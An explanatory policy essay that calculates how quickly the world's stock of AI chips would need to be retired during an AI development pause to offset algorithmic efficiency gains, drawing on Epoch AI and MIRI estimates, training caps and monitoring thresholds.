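# How fast AI chips would have to be retired to offset algorithmic progress during a pause

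## Why effective compute keeps growing during a pause

A pause in AI development is a law or international agreement that temporarily stops anyone from building more capable AI systems, usually to give safety research time to catch up. Most proposals do this by controlling computing power, because the most capable systems require enormous computations on specialised chips, and inspectors can find and count chips more easily than ideas. But people's ability to build such systems can still grow during a pause, since factories may go on making chips and researchers may go on finding ways to get more out of each one. One possible remedy is to shrink the world's stock of AI chips fast enough to offset this growth.

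### What the chips do, and how to count them

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of words. Running the finished model, called inference, takes only the prediction step. Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. According to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, this parallelism is why graphics processors and similar chips do the work so much better than ordinary processors.

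Laboratories can use the same chips to answer customers' questions (inference), train new models, and run experiments that test new methods. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research share went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. If large training runs were banned, laboratories could therefore still use most of their chips for inference and experiments.

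A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures speed. It is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip with a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts other chips by comparing their peak rates. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these peak rates. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.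 If those chips ran at 40% of their peak and could all share one job, they could repeat GPT-3's training in about eight minutes.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that cut the computation needed to reach a given capability. A February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

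A good example from the essay is gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimates that training it took the same amount of computation as training GPT-3. A rough check supports this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller, so a little over 210,000. If we assume the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Higher utilisation would bring the figure closer to 5 × 10²³, which is still close to GPT-3's.

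*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Guessing scores about 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scores between 80.4% and 85.3%, depending on how long the model reasons before it answers.

Part of the explanation is that gpt-oss-20b is designed to use only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for any one token, so each token takes about a fiftieth of the compute it took with GPT-3, and the same compute budget covers roughly 14 trillion tokens. (OpenAI says only that the dataset held trillions.) The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also trained the newer model to reason step by step, its figure for H100-hours may not cover that stage, and reasoning takes extra compute with every answer. Reasoning accounts for some of the gap of about forty points, though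 probably not most of it, since the model scores 80.4% at its lowest reasoning setting. From this case, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year, but other estimates differ widely.

### Effective compute

If better methods let each chip do more, and there are also more chips, the two gains multiply. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of neural networks, fell 44-fold by 2019. For 2012 to 2018, they used a more conservative 25-fold gain and multiplied it by the 300,000-fold growth in the computation used in the largest experiments. This gave them an estimate, which they described as speculative, that "effective compute" had grown 7.5-million-fold. They defined this growth as how much researchers would have had to scale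 up 2012 methods to reach 2018 capabilities.

The same idea fits the whole world's stock of chips:

E = A × C

C is the installed base, the total computing power of all AI chips able to run, measured in H100-equivalents. A is the accumulated efficiency gain from algorithmic progress, set to 1 on the day the pause begins. E is effective compute, the number of H100-equivalents that, using the methods from the day the pause began, would match what current chips can do with current methods.

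The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It treats an efficiency gain as equally large for small and large training runs, an assumption the Epoch AI essay questions. It also describes distillation poorly. Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, reduces the compute needed to copy a capability once somebody has reached it, but does not by itself enable a higher one.

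To illustrate what happens in a pause, suppose the installed base is 100 units. Purely to keep the arithmetic easy, suppose also that methods get twice as good every year and that the chip stock doubles every year while the factories run.

| Years into the pause | A | C with factories running | E with factories running | C with no new chips | E with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
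| 1 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 6,400 | 100 | 800 |

Nobody trains a frontier model in any of these years, but if the ban ends after the third, developers can start with 64 times the effective compute that existed when it began. Closing the factories as well reduces this to eight times, which is much better but still far from no growth. A ban on training runs changes the figures in the table only to the extent that it slows A.

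The pause would probably slow A somewhat, because researchers learn from large runs. It would not stop A from growing, because much of the work that raises A happens in small experiments, data preparation and the training that follows the main run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can put a better training method straight into their next run, and that a more efficient way of running models lowers costs immediately. It also describes algorithmic research as intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early, in which case A could rise even faster.

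Growth in C matters even if A stays constant. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries that both pause while their installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. In the paper's worked example, the weaker country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it waited until month 24, even though the gap in capability was just as wide. The inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements, so the exact months deserve little weight, but the shorter catch-up time follows from the growth in chips.

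A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), makes the point more neatly. If a laboratory that normally puts half of its computing power into making models more capable starts a year late, it can follow its original path exactly with an eighth of its computing power, because the total quadrupled during that year.

### Overhang and its three sources

Overhang is the gap between the capability that existing chips and methods could produce and the capability that somebody has built. Competition normally keeps it small, because companies use the chips and methods they have. During a pause, it can widen every month. If the pause then ends abruptly, or somebody cheats, capability can jump rather than rise gradually. People disagree about how much harm this would do.

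The gap can grow because of more chips, better chips, or better methods. Hernandez and Brown similarly split the growth of effective compute between 2012 and 2018 into improved hardware, greater spending together with the use of more chips in parallel, and improved algorithms. C is measured in H100-equivalents rather than chips so that it reflects both more chips and better chips. An owner who replaces a million H100s with a million TPUv7s has the same number of chips but 2.3 times the computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold annually.

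A reflects better methods, which are by far the hardest of the three to stop. A government can close a chip factory and make sure it stays closed, but an improved training recipe fits in a file and works on chips already installed.

### Retirement, training caps and idle chips

If A cannot be held constant, the other factor has to fall. Retirement means taking a chip out of use so that it cannot return to service quickly. A company that sells its old H100s to another data centre has not retired them, because the same number of chips remain in use.

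A training cap, by contrast, is a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use in one training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as a first filter for finding models that may pose a high risk. The most detailed recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The monitoring threshold supports the cap because 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A million H100s would need only about 42 minutes at that speed, so the cap restrains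 their owner only for as long as the owner obeys it or inspectors can enforce it.

Switching chips off for a while has a similar weakness. An idle chip can still run, so it still counts towards C, and its owner can restart it about as fast as the power and cooling allow. Retiring chips adds a longer delay. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in existence might make the breakout time, the interval between a country's decision to break the agreement and its success, too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain. They still chose to keep and monitor the chips, as a compromise that preserves the use of existing AI.

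### A ceiling that moves down

The idea that limits on computing power must tighten as methods improve predates these drafts. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *Time* magazine that this was far too little. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and the shutdown of all large clusters of AI chips. It also proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would be lowered over the years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms.

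Later proposals also allowed the limit on computation to fall over time, but in milder forms. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), would let an international agency lower its limit if better algorithms made that necessary. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the size at which clusters must be monitored has to fall threefold too. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would drop below a single H100 within three years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They consider monitoring on that scale undesirable even if it were possible, so they would restrict the algorithmic research itself.

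A falling ceiling of this kind limits how people may use their chips, or how many they may connect without supervision. Retirement reduces the stock of chips itself on the same schedule. In the example with no new chips and methods that double in efficiency every year, effective compute would stay at 100 if the installed base fell to 50 after one year and 25 after two. In practice, methods do not improve at exactly that rate, and the chips belong to companies and governments that paid a great deal for them. A retirement schedule depends on how fast C must fall to offset the rise in A.

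## Choosing which quantity to hold flat

Keeping compute flat can mean at least four things. Governments could hold constant the effective compute of all the world's chips, the largest group of chips one actor could use for a single training run, the number of copies of existing models the chips can run, or the largest training run the law allows. A policy that holds one constant can let another grow several-fold a year, so governments have to choose a quantity before they set a retirement rate.

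### The whole installed base

The installed base, C, matters most if a pause ends suddenly for everyone, because owners could then use every working chip with whatever methods had accumulated.

Epoch AI estimates C mainly from sales, and its data notes say the figures for individual chip types are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Sold chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

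The total doesn't account for who holds the chips. A million H100s in one building count the same as a million scattered across thousands of small clusters, though only the owner of the building could start a very large training run next week. The total also includes chips that do work unrelated to frontier AI, such as choosing which posts and ads people see on Meta's platforms. This is reasonable, because their owners could switch many of them to frontier AI.

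### The largest group of chips one actor could use

If the main fear is that one company or government will break the pause, the size of the largest group of chips one actor controls is a better measure. Outsiders can estimate it from satellite images, building permits, cooling equipment and companies' statements about their power supply.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it to others, so the main users differ from the main owners. For December 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates of usage are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million, or about 38% of the chips then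 running if the total was 16 million, and about half if it was 12 million. The individual figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The largest single data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, and its *AI data centers* later put that site at 7% of Colossus 2, which is consistent with the projection. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the end of 2025 it was 470,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the chips then running. Even a few per cent of the base is a lot of computing power. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could repeat the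 training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

This measure can change quickly without anyone buying or moving a chip. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Developers can also link several sites for one run if the connections between them are fast enough.

### Why the order of retirement matters

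Suppose the largest possible run needs 5% of the installed base, which is more than the biggest site held at the end of 2025 but less than half of OpenAI's fleet. Suppose also that methods become three times as efficient every year (g = 3). To keep A × C constant, the base has to shrink to a third of its size each year. The table starts from a base of 100 units and compares retiring the smaller clusters first with shrinking every site at the same pace.

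| Years | A | Base | Chips in largest run, small clusters retired first | Effective compute of that run | Chips in largest run, all sites cut equally | Effective compute of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3 | 5 | 15 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 11.1 | 5 | 45 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 2.7 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 100 | 0.2 | 5 |

If the authorities retire small clusters first, retirement does not limit the largest run until 95% of all chips are gone, which takes ln 20 / ln 3, or 2.7 years. By then the run has 20 times its starting effective compute, even though the authorities have met their target for total effective compute every year.

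Starting with the largest sites works much faster. To hold Colossus 2's effective compute flat for a year at g = 3, its owner would have to cut it from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to about 370,000, and no other site could exceed that limit. Epoch AI's June 2026 list, which includes projections, has nine sites above the limit by the end of 2026, with a total of about 7.1 million H100-equivalents. Trimming all nine to the limit would remove 3.8 million, whereas removing two-thirds of the installed base would mean retiring more than 10 million even at its end-2025 size. The list is incomplete, so the real number of large sites may be higher. A limit on the size of sites would also need a limit on linking them.

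### Longer runs

A developer can partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, because the computation in a training run equals the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. A developer who loses two-thirds of a cluster can still finish the same run by taking three times as long.

If retirement continues during the run, though, running longer only helps up to a point. At g = 3, a cluster that shrinks in step with the base has a third of its chips after one year and a ninth after two. Even a run that never ended would do only as much computation as the original cluster could do in 1 / ln 3 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months. That is about 3.6 times what the original cluster could do in three months. The limit is less firm for capability, because a developer who switched to better methods partway through would get more out of that computation.

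Retiring chips also changes the incentive to delay a training run. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run by weighing extra training time against the better methods and hardware available to a developer who starts later. In a simplified version, if the number of chips stays constant and methods triple in efficiency every year, a developer with a fixed deadline does best by starting 11 months before it. Starting earlier adds computing time but commits the developer to older methods. If two-thirds of the chips are retired each year, waiting brings better methods but proportionally fewer chips, so it no longer helps. A developer violating the pause would then do best to start at once and run for as long as possible, which would give inspectors more time to notice.

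### The capacity to run many copies

Some dangers don't require a new model, because someone could run a very large number of copies of an existing one to carry out cyberattacks or AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on training are no longer enough once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can automate much of AI development.

A natural measure is the number of tokens the chips can generate per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this for Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with a trillion parameters, running on all of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's supply. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second for fairly short requests, but only 500 million if each request included 128,000 tokens of input, as in long programming jobs. Even at the lower rate, the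 chips would run about 14 million copies at once if each copy generated 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed the estimate allows.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a poor measure of this capacity. They count arithmetic operations and ignore memory, but memory speed often limits how fast chips can run a model. To write each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for all the text so far.

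This matters for retirement because newer chips tend to be better at running agents than their H100-equivalent ratings indicate. Owners who met their quota by retiring their oldest chips would probably lose a smaller share of their capacity to run agents than of their H100-equivalents. Better measures are starting to appear. One benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays real programming tasks and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt. But the count depends on which model the agents run on, and it can't be used to detect that somebody is training a more dangerous model.

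### The FLOP allowed in a legal run

A training cap deals with new models directly. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

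MIRI's main reason for setting the limit so low is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Developers can calculate a model's training FLOP in advance, but they can measure its capabilities only after training it. However, FLOP are only a rough guide to capability. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, 2025). xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but the model was not markedly better than its rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

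To hold the capability of legal models flat at g = 3, regulators would have to lower the ban threshold to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. After 4.2 years it would reach 10²², where monitoring now begins. If the monitoring threshold fell by the same factor, it would be at 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of peak speed can perform in three days. MIRI chose 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident, which they could hardly avoid doing if the threshold were 10²⁰.

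The monitoring threshold for clusters would also have to fall threefold a year. MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably find a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025. It calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each chip works about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier five-year estimate. A hidden cluster of 64 chips would need six months.

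Progress may not be steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at g = 3, and a timetable for lowering the cap could not have allowed for it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research and let monitored runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. If both measures worked, A would stop rising and the thresholds could stay where they are.

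Lowering a cap costs far less than retiring chips and limits everyone who complies from the first day, but anyone who decides to cheat still has the chips. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could do about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which is 3,400 times the proposed limit. Retirement at g = 3 would reduce this to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ after three years, still more than 100 times the limit, and better algorithms would by then make each operation 27 times as effective. The site's owner could therefore build roughly as capable a model by cheating after three years as on the first day. Retiring chips on this schedule keeps the benefit of cheating from growing, but the cap would still have to be enforced.

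### Total effective compute, with a condition on shares

The best quantity to hold constant when setting a retirement rate is A × C, where C is the whole installed base of chips and A is algorithmic efficiency. Retirement reduces C directly, and officials can estimate C from factory output without first guessing who will cheat or what they will do with the chips.

The danger from any one actor depends on frontier-relevant compute, the effective compute that one actor could bring to bear on training or running a model at or beyond the most capable level. If s is the share of the base that this actor could use, then

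F = A × s × C

and F stays constant along with A × C as long as s does not rise. In the table, s rose from 5% to 100% when small clusters went first, which accounts for the whole 20-fold increase.

Without a rule against it, a company's share s may well rise during a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry, and a company could still rent or buy other people's chips. Governments have less room to increase their share if they are already far ahead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the US government seized every chip on its territory, it would control most of the world's AI compute, so the world total is already close to the right measure for it.

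The target must therefore require the largest sites, and the largest fleets under one actor's control, to shrink at least as fast as the total stock of chips. Inspectors should also track memory speed separately, since H100-equivalents don't fully measure the capacity to run copies of a model.

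## Calculating the retirement rate

If methods triple in efficiency every year, governments have to retire two-thirds of the remaining chips each year to keep A × C, the product of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, constant. More generally, if efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, they have to retire a fraction 1 − 1/g of the remaining chips.

### The basic rate

Algorithmic progress multiplies A by the efficiency multiplier, g, every year, so after t years A equals gᵗ. If C₀ is the installed base on the day the pause begins, effective compute stays level as long as

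gᵗ × C = C₀, or C = C₀ / gᵗ

At the end of the first year the base has to be C₀ / g, so the share to remove is

r = 1 − 1/g

The share given by this formula does not depend on the size of the base. In each later year, the authorities remove the same share of a smaller stock. If they remove chips monthly, the monthly share is 1 − 1/g^(1/12).

| g | Removed per year | Removed per month | Base halves every | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
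|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 3.3% | 20.5 months | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.6% | 12 months | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 67% | 8.7% | 7.6 months | 33% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 17.5% | 3.6 months | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 60 | 98% | 28.9% | 2.0 months | 1.7% | 0.0005% | 0.0000001% |

Each monthly removal of 8.7% applies only to the chips still left, so twelve of them remove two-thirds of the opening base rather than 105%. The authorities would therefore remove the most chips in the early months. At g = 3, they would have to remove 42% of the opening base in the first half of the year and 24% in the second. Equal monthly batches would also meet the year-end target, but effective compute would be 16% above its starting level after seven months. At g = 10, equal batches would let it rise by as much as 86%.

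At g = 3, five years of retirement would reduce the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to about 82,000 worldwide, roughly as many as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has. At g = 10, it would leave 200.

Researchers often report progress as a doubling time rather than a yearly factor. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if each year's innovations halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months. The installed base must therefore halve as often as efficiency doubles. For a doubling time of T months, the yearly factor is g = 2^(12/T).

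The same paper estimates a doubling time of about nine months for image classifiers, which gives g = 2.5 and a retirement rate of 61%. Hernandez and Brown found a doubling time of 16 months, which would require a rate of only 41%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) has a median estimate of 8.4 months, so g = 2.7 and r = 63%, but its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Governments would have to retire 44% of the base each year at the slow end of that interval and 84% at the fast end. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses g = 3, a round figure that is convenient for worked examples, though which value to use is a separate question.

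### Retiring too few chips

Suppose governments retire some chips but fewer than the formula requires. A share 1 − r of the base survives the year, and better methods make each surviving chip g times as effective. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of

g(1 − r)

a year. The table shows the result at g = 3.

| Retired per year | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time until it reaches ten times its starting level |
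|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.1 years |
| 9% | 2.73 | 2.3 years |
| 25% | 2.25 | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 1.50 | 5.7 years |
| 67% | 1.00 | never |

The 9% row illustrates natural losses, which are chips that leave service because they fail or age. Losses at that rate would delay tenfold growth by about ten weeks.

Conversely, a retirement rate of r offsets algorithmic progress at a rate of g = 1/(1 − r). A 9% loss offsets only g = 1.10, a 25% loss offsets 1.33, and a 50% loss offsets 2. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* treats depreciation as negligible because new chips arrive far faster than old ones wear out. That reason would no longer apply if the factories closed, but wear would still do very little to limit effective compute unless algorithmic progress were extremely slow.

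The benefit of retirement also rises faster at higher rates. Going from no retirement to 25% a year delays tenfold growth in effective compute by nine months, whereas going from 25% to 50% delays it by nearly three more years. A programme that gets halfway to its target rate therefore achieves much less than half of the intended benefit. Governments would also fall short if they met their target but had underestimated g. If they retire two-thirds of the base each year while methods improve tenfold, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is faster than it would grow at g = 3 with no retirement at all.

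### Adding new production

All of this assumes that the factories have stopped. If they add an amount p × C₀ during the year, the base would reach (1 + p) × C₀ without any retirement. The target is still C₀ / g, so the amount to remove, as a share of the opening base, is

1 + p − 1/g

By Epoch AI's figure, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, so a base of 100 units today was about 38 units a year earlier, and production added the other 62. If factories only repeated last year's output, p would be 0.62. At g = 3, governments would then have to retire about 128% of the opening base, meaning every chip that existed on the first day and nearly half of those made since.

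Assuming that chip output will only match last year's is cautious. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that this is down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, p would be about 1.5, and governments would have to remove more than twice the opening base in the first year.

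The problem gets worse in later years if output stays at 62 units a year, because the permitted base keeps shrinking. It would be 33 units after one year, 11 after two and 3.7 after three. By then, three weeks of production would fill the whole allowance, and nearly all the chips produced would have to be destroyed. Production therefore has to stop before retirement can offset algorithmic progress.

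Even then, the number of running chips can rise for a while as owners install chips already delivered. If 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, as in Epoch AI's reference scenario, installing the other 4 million could have increased the running base by 25%. With p = 0.25 and g = 3, the amount to remove is 92% of the running base rather than 67%. But 25 of those 92 percentage points could come from chips not yet installed, which owners would presumably give up more readily than running ones.

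### Counting computing power instead of chips

Like C, p has to be measured in H100-equivalents, because AI chips differ so much in speed. In Epoch AI's conversion, an Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. An A100, the main Nvidia chip before the H100, counts as 0.32, Google's TPU v5e as 0.20, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China, as 0.15. One B200 can therefore do about as many operations per second as eight A100s or 17 H20s. These ratios are for 8-bit numbers, but Epoch AI says other number formats would give much the same result in most cases.

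If the quota were set by number of chips, owners could meet it by retiring their weakest ones. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales estimates, which are incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, add up to about 20.7 million chips, or 18.1 million H100-equivalents. The weakest third of those chips provides only 8% of the computing power, and the weakest two-thirds provides 38%. If governments ordered two-thirds of the world's chips retired and owners chose the weakest, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 1.85 that year at g = 3. Retiring two-thirds would fully offset that rate of algorithmic progress only if the retired chips provided two-thirds of the computing power.

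Limits on production have the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a factory held to a constant number of chips a year would still add more computing power each year than the year before. Computing power can rise much faster than the number of chips when a new generation arrives. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the number of Google chips shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled.

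### The cost of starting late

Governments must find chips before they can retire them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes locating existing chips through a combination of supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. This search takes time, and algorithmic progress continues in the meantime.

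The table shows the situation at g = 3 on the day removals begin. "Cut needed" is the share of that day's base that the authorities would have to retire at once to bring effective compute back to its level at the start of the pause. The columns in which factories keep running assume the factories repeat last year's output.

| Delay | Effective compute, factories closed | Cut needed | Effective compute, factories running | Cut needed |
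|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.32 times the start | 24% | 1.52 times | 34% |
| 6 months | 1.73 times | 42% | 2.26 times | 56% |
| 12 months | 3.00 times | 67% | 4.85 times | 79% |

If the factories closed on the first day, a delay in starting retirements would leave fewer months to remove the same number of chips by the end of the year. After a six-month delay, the authorities would have to retire 16.7% of the remaining base every month to meet the year-end target, almost double the normal 8.7%. They could instead start at the normal rate without catching up. Effective compute would then stop growing, but it would stay at 1.73 times its original level for as long as the schedule lasted.

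If the factories keep running, a delay also increases the amount that must be retired. Each month of production at last year's rate adds about 5% of the opening base. Six months would raise the amount to remove in the first year from 67% to 97% of that base, even if production then stopped. Chip factories are fewer and easier to find than the chips, so governments could close them while still searching for existing chips.

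### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table of rates treats g as constant, but progress may come in bursts. The general rule, C = C₀ / A, holds however A grows. A year at g = 2 followed by a year at g = 5 leaves 10% of the base, the same as two years at about 3.2, but the chips are retired on a different schedule. A sudden jump is harder to offset. If a discovery as large as the transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold gain, spread within weeks, governments would have to retire 86% of the remaining base in those weeks to keep effective compute level.

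The formula also uses one efficiency figure for all uses and sizes of training run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) has a more general version, in which a model's performance is a function of its compute budget and that function improves over time. Multiplying A by C is the special case in which a year's progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every budget. Gains can also differ between uses. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress deals mainly with training, while the capacity to run agents recently rose about 1.8-fold per H100-equivalent in a year. Offsetting that gain alone would require retiring about 43% of the base a year. Some of the gain probably came from newer chips with faster memory, and that part would end when production did.

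Finally, the calculation assumes that g does not depend on the number of chips. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so large-scale retirement might slow algorithmic progress, and the required rate would then be lower than 1 − 1/g. Later calculations let g vary and fall as chips are retired, but they still apply a single efficiency figure to all uses.

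## Choosing a figure for algorithmic progress

Published estimates of g, the yearly efficiency multiplier, run from about 1.3 to 60. Governments would have to retire less than a quarter of the remaining chips each year at the low end of that range and 98% at the high end. Researchers disagree partly because the data are poor and partly because they are measuring different things, some of which matter more to a pause than others.

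### Estimates from training compute

People still often quote g = 3, which comes from Epoch AI's paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. For 231 language models, Epoch AI compared the computation used in training with how well the model predicted text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. When Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with newer data, it widened to a g of 1.5 to 64.

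This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the improvement since then has come from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Even for the older models, methods improved as the amount of computation grew, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

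Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation, F, as follows:

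capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with last year's recipe would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much computation to get the same improvement, so g is about 6.

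The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a g of about 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Ho and colleagues find the Llama 3.1 figure suspicious but have no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50. They also tracked the models with the best recipes, whether or not those were the most capable, and got a g of 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and gets much higher numbers. For each of many capability levels, it finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the required computation fell. The median line gives a g of 16. The 60 in the title is an average that weights the levels subjectively. Overall, MIRI expected a g of about 20 for the following year,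 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

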